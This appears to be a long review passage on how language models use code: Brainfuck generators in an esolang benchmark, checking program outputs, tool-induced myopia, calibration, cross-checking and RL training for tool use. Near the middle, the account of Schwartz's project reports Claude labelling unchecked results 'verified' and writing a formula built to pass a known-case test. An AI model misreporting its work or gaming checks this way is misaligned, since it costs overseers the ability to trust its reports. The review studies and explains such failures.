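The strongest agents did much the same in Brainfuck and Befunge-98. Instead of writing the rare language, they wrote a Python program whose output was code in that language. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming. A toy version shows why it helps:

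```python
code, pos = "", 0

def at(cell, text):              # move to a cell, then add commands
    global code, pos
    code += ">" * (cell - pos) + "<" * (pos - cell) + text
    pos = cell

A, B = 0, 1
at(A, ",")                       # read the first digit
at(B, ",")                       # read the second digit
at(B, "["); at(A, "+"); at(B, "-]")        # add B to A
at(B, "+" * 6)
at(B, "["); at(A, "-" * 8); at(B, "-]")    # subtract 48 from A
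at(A, ".")                       # print the result
print(code)
```

This prints exactly the Brainfuck program shown earlier. The function `at` tracks the current cell and works out the arrows, so the author can refer to cells by name instead of counting them. Miscounted cells were a typical error in *EsoLang-Bench*.

Opus wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. For the fourth problem, adding two integers, it submitted 1,884 characters of handwritten code, which failed. Although nothing in the prompt suggested this approach, Opus then wrote a Python library that generated Brainfuck code, storing numbers digit by digit with a separate cell for the sign. The library produced a 24,500-character program that passed all six tests, and Opus kept using the library for later problems.

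In another recorded session, Opus started writing a generator as soon as it read the same problem. The first version passed two of six tests. Opus traced the failures to large and negative numbers and rewrote the generator without editing the Brainfuck code. Much later, when it needed the least common multiple of two numbers, it planned to combine its existing routines for multiplication and the greatest common divisor.

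Sharma and colleagues then banned generators. In Brainfuck, Opus fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Both models also solved far fewer problems in Befunge-98. The generators didn't have to be written in Python. With JavaScript generators, GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems and Opus solved 63. With Rust generators, they solved 79 and 55.

The ban probably overstates the effect of generators somewhat, because it also took away the shell, and without a shell an agent can't write a script that tries a program on many inputs. Keeping the shell and rejecting only generated code would have been a cleaner test.

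Sharma and colleagues report on their website that the ban barely affected Whitespace and Shakespeare. That is plausible for Shakespeare, which is close to English. The Whitespace result is harder to reconcile with the paper, which says that agents need a script to write Whitespace because ordinary text editing tends to corrupt the program.

### Passing the method to weaker agents

To test whether the weaker agents only lacked the idea of writing a generator, Sharma and colleagues gave three of them written advice based on Opus's work. The advice was to treat Python as a compiler, build reusable routines for numbers, test unusual inputs, and fix the generator instead of its output. In a second test, the agents also received working code, but no solutions to the problems. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 80.

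| Agent | Language | No help | Advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice made little difference, but with the library code Sonnet matched Opus in Brainfuck and did better than it in Befunge-98. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently use such a library but not build a reliable one. Haiku couldn't do much even with the library.

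The gain in Befunge-98 is puzzling because the only code supplied for that language was a simple simulator, and the agents could already run the benchmark's interpreter without limit. A Python simulator may be easier to call from a test script or to modify to show each step, but the paper doesn't test this.

### Free testing and a workspace that lasts

More test runs helped only some of the agents. Sharma and colleagues limited the agents to 3, 5, 15 or 30 test runs per problem. Opus improved in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98 as the limit rose, Sonnet improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku solved almost nothing at any limit. Extra runs are of little use to an agent that doesn't know what to change after a failed run.

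Keeping files from one problem to the next probably mattered too, since a tested library makes later problems easier. Opus was allowed up to 30 runs but most often solved a Brainfuck problem within its first three. On the first 20 Befunge-98 problems, it used about half as many tokens as Sonnet. But Sharma and colleagues didn't test agents whose files disappeared after each problem, so the size of this effect is unknown.

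Brainfuck is the best language for comparing the two studies, because the March paper also includes a small test of coding agents there:

| Set-up | OpenAI model | Claude model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calls with feedback, *EsoLang-Bench* | 5 (GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4) | not tested |
| Coding agents, March paper | 11 (GPT-5.2 Codex) | 10 (Opus 4.5) |
| Coding agents without generators, follow-up | 29 (GPT-5.4) | 27 (Opus 4.6) |
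| Coding agents with generators, follow-up | 79 (GPT-5.4) | 64 (Opus 4.6) |

The last two rows cover the same models, so the difference between them comes from generators and the shell. The earlier steps are harder to explain. The March agents could already use an interpreter, and Claude Code kept its context from one problem to the next, yet they solved only 10 or 11 problems. Newer models, unlimited test runs and the instruction to keep trying could all have contributed to the rise after that.

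### Reasoning outside the training data

In March, Sharma and Chopra wrote that the results suggest "fundamental limitations rather than incremental capability gaps". On their website, they went further and said that code generation relies on memorised training data instead of genuine reasoning. Their main evidence was that no model had solved anything above the easiest level. Three months later, GPT-5.4 solved all but one of the problems in four of the five languages, including the hardest level. The low scores therefore showed that models did badly when they had to write an unfamiliar language directly, with few chances to test, rather than a general inability to reason about it.

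The original benchmark should have suggested this. To show that the documentation was sufficient, one of the benchmark's authors used it to write correct solutions to most of the problems. But the author could also check programs with the interpreter while working, so those conditions were much closer to the follow-up than to the prompts the models received.

The follow-up doesn't establish that models reason equally well about anything new. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the best method moved most of the task back into Python, which the models know extremely well. When GPT-5.4 had to write Brainfuck directly, it solved 36% of problems that it could solve perfectly in Python. The languages aren't entirely new either. Brainfuck dates from 1993, and programmers have written many compilers for it, so models may have seen the idea of generating Brainfuck code. Sharma and colleagues don't claim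 that the languages are absent from the training data.

The agents also had unusually good feedback, because the interpreter follows fixed rules and an agent can easily work out the correct output in Python. A physics problem like the one with the ball on the rod provides no comparable feedback. The 80 problems are standard exercises with clear statements, so solving them is weak evidence that an agent could formulate an unusual problem.

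Sharma and colleagues propose creating a new language for future tests, so that no model could have seen it before. The tests could also vary whether the agent may use Python and how much information the interpreter returns, to distinguish learning the new rules from translating them into familiar ones.

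## Judging an answer that came from a program

When a program runs without error and prints a number, the answer looks confirmed. The number comes from outside the language model, often to several decimal places, and the final program leaves no error message behind. But a clean run supports the formulation only if a program with a wrong formulation would have been less likely to run. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

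$$\frac{P(F \mid R)}{P(\neg F \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid F)}{P(R \mid \neg F)} \cdot \frac{P(F)}{P(\neg F)}$$

Here $F$ means that the formulation is correct, $\neg F$ that it is wrong, and $R$ that the program ran without error. If programs for the wrong problem run without error as often as programs for the right one, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds stay the same. In practice the fraction may be slightly larger than 1, because a model that misunderstands a problem may also write worse code.

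Letting the model revise its code pushes this fraction towards 1, because the model can keep fixing errors until the program runs, whether or not it understood the problem. In *ReLoop*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a system that repairs and tests optimisation programs. With the strongest model they tried, the share of programs that ran rose from 72.1% to 100%, but the share that were correct rose only from 22.6% to 31.1%.

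A correct final value doesn't prove that the program is right. Li and Hai made 5,545 faulty versions of correct optimisation programs, and 23.8% of them still returned the right value. *OptArgus* (2026) describes typical faults of this kind, such as turning an exact requirement into an upper limit or allowing fractions of items that only come whole.

### Right answers with gaps in the reasoning

A model can also use code to reach the right answer without justifying it. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) call it "tool-induced myopia" when a model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute, for example by checking many cases and treating the result as a proof. Using code for an exact calculation doesn't count as myopia if the model also gives the necessary derivation.

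Fatahi Bayat and colleagues posted their study in November 2025 and published it at ACL, a language processing conference, in July 2026. Their benchmark, PyMath, has 1,679 competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient. GPT-5 selected the problems. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 40 themselves, and they both agreed with 76.2% of GPT-5's choices for this category.

Seven models attempted 1,000 of the problems with and without a code interpreter. The researchers used four measures, and applied the last three only to solutions with correct answers:

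- the percentage of correct final answers
- the percentage of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution leaves out
- a score for the correctness of individual steps, from a small model trained on about 800,000 labelled steps
- how often GPT-5, comparing a solution written with the tool and one written without it, judged the tool solution to have fewer errors

In the table, arrows run from text-only to tool use.

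| Model | Correct answers | Missing steps | Step score | GPT-5 prefers tool solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 93.0 → 88.9 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 88.6 → 85.9 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 73.6 → 67.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 57.5 → 50.2 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 65.0 → 68.5 | 47.3 |
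| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 81.5 → 78.8 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 77.9 → 57.8 | 58.6 |
| Average | 37.8 → 43.3 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 76.7 → 71.1 | 47.6 |

With the tool, average accuracy rose by 5.5 points, while the three measures of reasoning got worse on average. Most of the gain in accuracy came from o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models whose tool solutions GPT-5 preferred, though only barely for o4-mini. So the models that gained most from code did not clearly reason worse with it. Contrary to the average trend, GPT-4.1 mini also got slightly fewer answers right with the tool, and Gemini 2.0 Flash got a better step score.

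The measures are imperfect. Claude Opus 4 had the largest fall in step score, yet GPT-5, acting as judge, rated Claude's tool solutions better by a wide margin. The step scorer also gave its lowest text-only score to GPT-5, even though GPT-5 solved the most problems. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues note that such scorers do badly on long solutions in which a model corrects itself. The count of missing steps rose for every model, but it also goes up when a valid solution takes a different route from the reference. Even the text-only solutions left out 46% of the reference steps.

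GPT-5 also checked solutions, including its own, for missing steps and types of error. It found more logic errors and unsupported assumptions in solutions that used the tool, and fewer arithmetic errors. Its preference for text-only solutions grew with the number of tool calls, but harder problems probably prompt more calls, so the calls may not be the cause.

A manual audit comes closest to checking these verdicts. Two of the researchers read the ten most suspicious tool solutions from each model. These solutions had correct answers but left out the most reference steps, the step scorer had found errors in them, and GPT-5 had preferred the text-only versions. The researchers found tool-induced myopia in 38 of the 70 (54.3%). Because these were the worst cases, the rate among all correct solutions is probably much lower.

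In one of their examples, the problem is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran a search up to some limit and found the sets starting at 1, 2 and 6. It wrote that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions". That conclusion is correct, but a search that stops at a limit doesn't prove it.

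A short argument would have completed the proof. If the smallest number is $n$, two of the products add up to at least $n(n+3) + (n+1)(n+2)$, while the third is at most $(n+4)(n+5)$. A solution therefore needs

$$2n^2 + 6n + 2 \le n^2 + 9n + 20$$

which is the same as $(n-6)(n+3) \le 0$. So $n$ can't exceed 6, and the program only has to check six cases.

### Two remedies

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The simpler one adds an instruction to treat code and its results "only as helpful hints" and to derive the solution mathematically. GPT-5 rated the resulting solutions better than those from ordinary tool use 52.7% of the time, but GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to its text-only score of 24.6%.

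The other remedy is preference training, in which a model learns to favour one response in each pair. The preferred response was a solution that GPT-4.1 had written with the extra instruction. The other was the same solution, partly rewritten to rely on tool output and skip some of the reasoning. Both responses had the same results, so the model couldn't learn to tell them apart by correctness.

After this training, GPT-5 preferred the new solutions 58.2% of the time, and the share of missing steps fell from 49.9% to 46.6%. Accuracy rose to 27.6%, a gain of only six problems in 1,000. The step score fell from 85.9 to 82.9 with the instruction and to 83.3 with the training. Preference training seems to make GPT-4.1's solutions more complete, but there is little evidence that it makes the answers more reliable.

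### Confidence in wrong answers

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, January 2026) found that running code makes models less overconfident. It measured calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The PyMath results might suggest the opposite, but the two studies are compatible because PyMath examines the reasoning behind correct answers, while *The Confidence Dichotomy* examines confidence in incorrect ones.

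Xuan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, in three versions: without tools, with a prompt that allowed tool use, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. For code, they used two years of the AIME competition and MATH-500, a set of mostly easier competition problems. For web search, they used two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. They then averaged each version's stated confidence on the questions that all three versions got wrong. Each cell below gives percentages for the three versions in that order.

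| Test | Tool | Accuracy | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2 / 4.4 / 18.2 | 96.8 / 91.5 / 86.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7 / 5.8 / 19.8 | 96.8 / 90.4 / 87.9 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4 / 48.6 / 77.0 | 97.1 / 91.3 / 89.0 |
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5 / 34.3 / 43.1 | 87.9 / 90.1 / 94.8 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7 / 22.4 / 27.4 | 85.9 / 91.1 / 96.7 |

After training, code lowered the model's confidence in wrong answers by 8 to 10 points, while search raised it by 7 to 11 points. The model was still badly overconfident with code, and stated 87% confidence in wrong answers, which a well-calibrated model would rarely do. The prompted version was also much less accurate with code than without it. On MATH-500, its accuracy fell by about 15 points while its confidence in wrong answers fell by only about 6, so its overall calibration may have got worse.

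The researchers then added stated confidence to the training reward. If $q$ is the confidence the model states, from 0 to 1, the reward for an answer is

$$\text{right: } 1 + \beta_1\big(1-(1-q)^2\big), \qquad \text{wrong: } -\beta_2 q^2$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much confidence matters. A right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, so the model can't gain by giving wrong answers with low confidence. With code, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 15.1 to 5.7 points on MATH-500, but only from 69.2 to 57.3 on AIME 2024.

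### Whether this holds for a wrong formulation

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference between the tools to their feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, which gives the model a reason for doubt, whereas a web search nearly always returns something. If they are right, code should lower the model's confidence mainly when it fails to run. Code that formulates the problem wrongly but runs without errors gives no such warning, and they acknowledge that a successful run doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Explicit errors don't always help either. The small model that answered questions about Beijing invented distances after its tool failed.

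There seems to be no direct test of this, which would require programs with known formulation errors and a record of the model's confidence before and after it reads the output. The closest evidence is in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), which compares the average probability that models gave to each token of their programs. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, CodeLlama's average was 0.956 for incorrect programs and 0.943 for correct ones. QwenCoder's averages were 0.920 and 0.897. On an easier test, correct programs had the higher average, but only by about 0.01. Token probability measures how predictable the code was to the model, not its stated confidence, and the study measured it while the models were writing rather than after they had read a result.

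In *Vibe physics*, physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a long calculation in particle physics. Claude produced plots that looked excellent, but the formula on which the whole paper depended was wrong, because Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz didn't notice the error at first. Claude also wrote "verified" about results it hadn't checked. This is one person's account of one project with a model that Anthropic has since replaced, but it shows that good-looking output can hide a wrong formulation even from an expert.

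Until someone runs the direct test, it seems safer to ignore a model's confidence and check the formulation. The checks below start with the easiest.

### Reading the program

A reader can first describe in words what the program computes, without looking at the question, and then compare that description with the question. The program that Qwen3-32B wrote for the ball on the rod, for example, prints $g$ regardless of the spring and friction. Describing the program can also reveal a rule that the written solution mentions but the code omits, which is another of the faults described in *OptArgus*.

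Checking a program by restating it in words fails if the person or model doing so misreads the question in the same way as the program's author. Translating solver input back into words has the same weakness. A model may also describe the program it meant to write instead of the one it wrote. When Schwartz asked Claude to verify some formulas, it produced documents containing coefficients that weren't in the paper.

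A strong model can nevertheless judge a formulation well by reading it. Li and Hai asked several models whether formulations matched the questions they came from, using 132 formulations with one planted change each and 60 correct ones. The last row shows Li and Hai's own method, which changes quantities in the problem and checks how the result changes.

| Reviewer | Faulty ones flagged | Correct ones flagged |
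|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.2% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 91.7% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, vote of five | 93.2% | 11.7% |
| Input-change tests | 47.7% | 0% |

DeepSeek-V4-flash found far more faults than the input-change tests did, but it also rejected some correct formulations. Most of these false alarms flagged the program for allowing fractional quantities, which the reference solutions also allowed. The model was as confident in the false alarms as in its correct verdicts. The comparison is slightly unfair to the input-change tests, because 24 of the planted changes were of kinds they can't detect in principle. They flagged 58.3% of the rest.

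The next check is to trace every printed value back to an input. In the rod program, the printed acceleration traces back only to $g$. This check catches invented data and numbers that the model worked out in prose and then hard-coded. Software can make this tracing easier. Lian and colleagues have their programs read every quantity from a separate table, and block repairs that overwrite the table, because they had seen models make up values.

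Tracing can't show that the formula connecting the inputs to the output is right. A complete program that adds the two distances along a line uses all the inputs and still prints $g$.

### Running the program on other inputs

A program's response to a changed input can reveal what a single output doesn't. For the ball on the rod, the acceleration at $l/2$ below P is

$$a = g\left[1 + (2\sqrt2-2)(1-\mu)\right]$$

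where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction and the stiffness is fixed at $k = 4mg/l$. Lowering $\mu$ from 0.5 to 0 should therefore raise the acceleration from $1.41g$ to $1.83g$. Qwen3-32B's program prints $g$ both times. A checker doesn't need the formula to see that this is wrong, because the ball is sliding down and removing friction has to make it accelerate faster.

The stiffness has to stay fixed because the question uses friction to determine it. If the program recalculated $k$, lowering the coefficient of friction would also make the spring stiffer. At $\mu = 0.25$, the acceleration would be $2.24g$ with a recalculated spring and $1.62g$ with the original, and at $\mu = 0$ the program would divide by zero. Before changing an input, the checker therefore has to decide what else should change with it.

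Testing a case with a known answer also helps. At P, the spring is horizontal and friction just balances the ball's weight, so the acceleration must be zero. The table shows the results of these tests, and of one that doubles the stiffness, for the formulation errors described earlier. Values are in units of $g$, and positive means downwards.

| Program | Original | No friction | Stiffness doubled | At P |
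|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.41 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B's program | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spring pulls towards O | −0.24 | 0.17 | −1.49 | 0 |
| Leaves out friction | 1.83 | 1.83 | 2.66 | 1.00 |
| Points friction the wrong way | 2.24 | 1.83 | 3.49 | 2.00 |
| Bases friction on the ball's weight | 1.33 | 1.83 | 2.16 | 0.50 |

Removing friction reveals the errors in Qwen3-32B's program and in the two programs that leave friction out or point it the wrong way. It doesn't reveal the error in the program where the spring pulls instead of pushing, because the acceleration still rises by exactly the right amount. That program also gives the right answer at P, where the spring has no vertical effect. Doubling the stiffness does reveal its error, since a stiffer spring should push the ball down harder. The program that bases friction on weight responds in the right direction to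 both changes but gives the wrong answer at P. Each error fails at least one test, but no single test catches them all.

An output that stays the same isn't always a fault. If the mass doubles and the program recalculates $k$, the correct acceleration doesn't change.

Li and Hai's results show that input-change tests also depend heavily on a statement of the problem that is independent of the program. With human annotations, the tests caught 42.9% of the programs that left out a constraint. When the tests had to rely on the program's own structure, they caught none, because that structure lacked the constraint too. Across all the planted changes, detection fell from 44.5% to 29.2%.

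ReLoop uses the 5% threshold that gave many false alarms on correct programs, and it also misses many faults. Zhang and colleagues, whose solver compares a written formulation with its code, ran ReLoop on 1,905 outputs in which the two disagreed. Among the outputs ReLoop judged, 1,109 had code that allowed decisions the written formulation ruled out, and ReLoop passed 1,090 of these (98%). In some of them the code may have been right and the formulation wrong, but that is unlikely to explain such a high pass rate. The gain in ReLoop's own results can't be credited to the test alone, because the system also uses a more structured prompt and repairs crashes.

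In Schwartz's project, Claude didn't know which known cases to check its work against, but once Schwartz named the standard checks, it ran each in about five minutes, and each exposed errors in the equations or the code. However, a wrong formula can pass such a check trivially. Claude once needed a formula that reduced to a simpler known result when a certain correction factor equalled 1. It wrote the known result multiplied by that factor, which was the wrong physics but was certain to pass the test.

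### Solving the problem a second way

A second formulation tests assumptions that the first one may have got wrong. For the rod problem, energy is a natural alternative to forces. If $s$ is the spring's length and $y$ the distance below P, the spring's stored energy and its vertical force on the ball are

$$U = \tfrac12 k(l-s)^2, \qquad -\frac{dU}{dy} = k(l-s)\frac{ds}{dy}$$

The spring gets longer as the ball moves down from P, so the force comes out positive, which means downwards. This method doesn't require assuming whether the spring pushes or pulls, so it would expose the error in the program where the spring pulls.

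A second formulation is a good check only on the steps that differ between the two methods, so it wouldn't expose Qwen3-32B's mistake. If the model again takes the spring's length to be $\frac{l}{2} + y$, the spring exerts no force at $y = \frac{l}{2}$ in either method, and both programs print $g$.

The last check is to compare the program's answer with one reached by written reasoning alone. Code and written reasoning tend to fail in different ways, and *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) uses this difference to save computation. Its method generates one written solution and one program, and stops if their answers agree. Two samples were enough for most problems, while earlier voting methods commonly used about 40 to reach their best accuracy. Voting over both kinds of solution was also more accurate than voting over either kind alone.

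When a written solution and a program disagree, there is an error, but the disagreement doesn't show where it is. For the rod problem, Qwen3-32B calculated $2.41g$ in text and $g$ with code, and both were wrong. *ACED* (2026) proposes starting from the most common answer among the sampled solutions, then using independently written programs as evidence for keeping it, switching to another sampled answer, or accepting one that only the programs produced. For a single important problem, it is probably better to find the first line on which the two solutions differ and check that line against the question.

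### Why two answers can share an error

Two attempts by one model aren't independent. Both depend on the same training, so an ambiguous phrase or a resemblance to a famous problem can mislead the model both times. If the model can see its first attempt while making the second, it may also copy the mistake.

Suppose that 20 of 100 problems contain a trap that leads the model to the same wrong answer every time. On the other 80, each attempt is right 90% of the time, and wrong answers never coincide. Two attempts will then agree on about 65 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so an answer they agree on is right 76% of the time. A single attempt is right 72% of the time, so checking that two attempts agree adds very little.

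Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often a model's repeated answers are right when they agree, using 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1 models collected by 53 participants in a graduate course. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its 50 attempts on 77% of the question runs. That answer was right in 52% of those runs, only slightly more often than the majority answer across all runs, which was right 48% of the time.

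GPT-4.1 wasn't prompted to reason step by step. With such a prompt, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was wrong in 28% of the cases where its answers agreed that strongly. Ding also found that some of the agreement came from a preference for options in certain positions. Agreement was more informative on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999 and two attempts seldom match by chance. Most programs also print answers that could take many values, so agreement between programs may be more informative than these GPQA results suggest, but the study didn't test programs.

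Using different models helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a June 2025 study, estimates that when two models both got a question wrong on the HELM leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Choosing at random among three wrong options would give 33%. The study also found more agreement between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

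Wrong answers overlapped even more in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models answered legal questions without tools, but a misread physics problem could produce the same pattern.

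If every model gets a problem wrong, no vote among them can produce the right answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that this happened on 5.2% of MATH-500 problems, so no method of choosing among the models' answers could score above 94.8%. For each of 130 GPQA questions, at least one of the 52 models gave the right answer, but a system would still have had to recognise it.

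### What cross-checking gains

Cross-checking still helps when many errors are random. In 2025, CodeSteer did much better on new tasks when GPT-4o tested its answers with separate code. Li and Hai had Qwen2.5-7B write eight candidate programs for each optimisation problem. The table compares the model's single most probable answer with a majority vote and with the best possible choice among the eight.

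| Problem set | One answer | Majority of eight | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4OPT | 35.1% | 39.3% | 50.6% |
| MAMO EasyLP | 37.7% | 43.6% | 56.7% |
| MAMO ComplexLP | 11.7% | 12.5% | 14.1% |
| IndustryOR | 5.7% | 6.8% | 9.1% |

Voting added four to six points on the two easier sets and about one point on the harder ones, where the model rarely wrote a correct program. When DeepSeek-V4-flash chose the program, the NL4OPT score rose to 43.9%. When it also wrote the programs, all the selection methods scored within half a point of each other, so cross-checking adds little on easy problems once the model is strong.

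Combining different kinds of check added little in one experiment. Of the 108 planted faults that the input-change tests could in principle detect, a DeepSeek-V4-flash vote alone caught 105, and the vote and the tests together caught 106. The input-change tests were still useful because they showed which quantity was responsible for a fault and raised no false alarms.

A model can also make its answer worse by acting on its own review. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* describes models that switch between correct and incorrect formulations, or rewrite code that was already right. A disagreement is therefore a reason to look at the question again rather than accept the latest version.

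Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's detailed calculations, and the models caught each other's errors. GPT also solved the hardest integral, and Claude then used the solution. Agreement among all three was a good sign, but in a few cases they had all missed the same terms, which Schwartz found only by going through the work by hand.

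## Training models so that tool use carries over

Checking an answer catches some errors after the model has made them. Training can prevent some of them, but nobody can train a model on every kind of problem it will meet. For unfamiliar problems, it matters whether skills learned on one kind of problem carry over to another. A model needs at least four of them:

- deciding when to call code
- formulating the problem as a program
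- recovering when a program fails
- using the output in the answer

A model can have some of these skills and lack others. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which GPT-5 wrote a program that gave the right solution but kept the wrong one it had reached by reasoning in text.

### What a reward for the final answer can teach

In GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times. Training then makes attempts with rewards above the group's average more likely and those with rewards below it less likely. The table shows five invented attempts at the question about the ball on the rod, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.6.

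| Attempt | Reward | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|
| The program crashes, the model fixes it and answers correctly | 1 | +0.4 |
| The program leaves out friction, but the model still picks the right statements | 1 | +0.4 |
| The model solves the problem by hand | 1 | +0.4 |
| The program is correct, but the model ignores its output | 0 | −0.6 |
| The program adds the distances along a line, and the model picks a false statement | 0 | −0.6 |

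The second attempt earns as much as the first despite its formulation error. In the fourth, training discourages a correct program along with the mistake that followed it. Over many problems this partly evens out, because correct programs lead to correct answers more often than faulty ones do, especially when the answer is hard to guess. A reward for the final answer can therefore teach formulation, but only on problems that the model sometimes gets right. If it makes $G$ attempts and each succeeds with probability $p$, the average squared difference between a reward $r_i$ and the group's average $\bar r$ is

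$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_i-\bar r)^2\big] = p(1-p)\Big(1-\frac1G\Big)$$

A model learns nothing from the rewards when it always fails or always succeeds. If it solves a problem 2% of the time, only about one in ten groups of five attempts contains a success. It is therefore very hard for the model to learn from rewards how to solve a kind of problem that it almost always formulates wrongly.

Recovering from a crash is easier to learn, because the error message appears during the attempt, when the model can still earn the reward. *ReTool* gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise, with nothing extra for code that ran. In one response, the model called a function it hadn't defined, read the error message, and added the definition, although its training examples had not explicitly taught self-correction. Such corrections became rarer after early training, as the model wrote fewer faulty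 programs.

The same model learned less about when not to use code. By the end of training, about 98% of its responses to competition problems contained code. That may suit these problems, but it gives the model little practice in recognising problems it should solve in prose. Rewarding correct answers also can't teach a model to decline an impossible question or to complete the reasoning behind an answer that is already right. Researchers have tried disrupted demonstrations to teach models to decline, and preference training to teach them to complete their reasoning.

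*ReTool* also includes a control that most of the other studies lack. The researchers trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on text-only demonstrations and then with text-only reinforcement learning. It scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 36.7% on AIME 2025 after 1,080 steps, while the copy that used code scored 67.0% and 49.3% after 400. This is good evidence that code improved the model's competition mathematics, but the researchers report no such control for other subjects.

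### Training on mathematics alone

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained Qwen2.5 models to use a Python interpreter on mathematics problems only, then tested them on other subjects. (This is yet another Chen, not the one who led *R1-Code-Interpreter* and *CodeSteer*.)

In their method, the prompt separates reasoning, tool calls and tool replies with fixed markers. The model ends every solution by calling a function named `answer`, so the final answer is easy to extract. The reward is the sum of two scores. The first is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The second is for format, and is 1 for a valid tool call, 0 for minor faults and −1 for an invalid call. The model could use the interpreter up to 5 times per problem at first and up to 10 times later.

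The table gives accuracy in per cent on GPQA, TheoremQA and WebInstruct. TheoremQA requires models to apply theorems from mathematics and science, and WebInstruct covers several disciplines.

| Model | GPQA | TheoremQA | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, text only | 32.4 | 41.4 | 60.4 |
| 7B, prompted to use the tool | 28.5 | 35.2 | 52.3 |
| 7B, trained | 35.6 | 50.3 | 73.6 |
| 32B, text only | 38.6 | 48.2 | 68.5 |
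| 32B, prompted to use the tool | 35.1 | 42.8 | 61.9 |
| 32B, trained | 46.4 | 57.4 | 82.3 |

Prompting alone lowered every score, and training more than reversed the loss. But the GPQA gain for the 7B model is weak evidence. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%, and the test has only 198 questions. Even if the four attempts at each question were independent, the 95% interval for the 3.2-point gain would be about ±5 points. The gains on TheoremQA are larger than chance would explain.

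Chen and colleagues did not train a text-only model in the same way for comparison. Reinforcement learning on mathematics might also have improved the models' written reasoning, so the gains can't be credited to tool use. The paper also describes the untrained models as the instruct version of Qwen2.5, while the trained ones apparently started from the base version, so the comparison before and after training may partly reflect the difference between versions.

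Some of the improvement probably comes from learning the answer format. When training started from a base model, its format score rose from 0.3 to 1.0. Without the two-part reward, the 7B model scored 60.2% on WebInstruct, no better than the untrained model did when answering in text. The untrained scores on MATH-500 also look too low. Answering in text, the 32B model scored 43.1%, less than the 7B model's 51.9%, and prompting the 7B model to use the tool cut its score to 18.0%. By contrast, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, measured 69.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before any further training.

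Scores also depend heavily on how the model is evaluated. The 32B *ReTool* model scored 42.3% on GPQA in this study, but the *ReTool* paper reports 58.7% for its model on the same question set. That 16-point gap is twice the largest GPQA gain in the table.

One of the printed solutions shows a skill that training on mathematics may not provide. The question gives the pressures of three gases in torr and an equilibrium constant of 0.060, and asks for the final pressure of nitric oxide. The model put the pressures into this equation:

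$$\frac{P_{\mathrm{NO}}^2\,P_{\mathrm{Cl_2}}}{P_{\mathrm{NOCl}}^2} = 0.060$$

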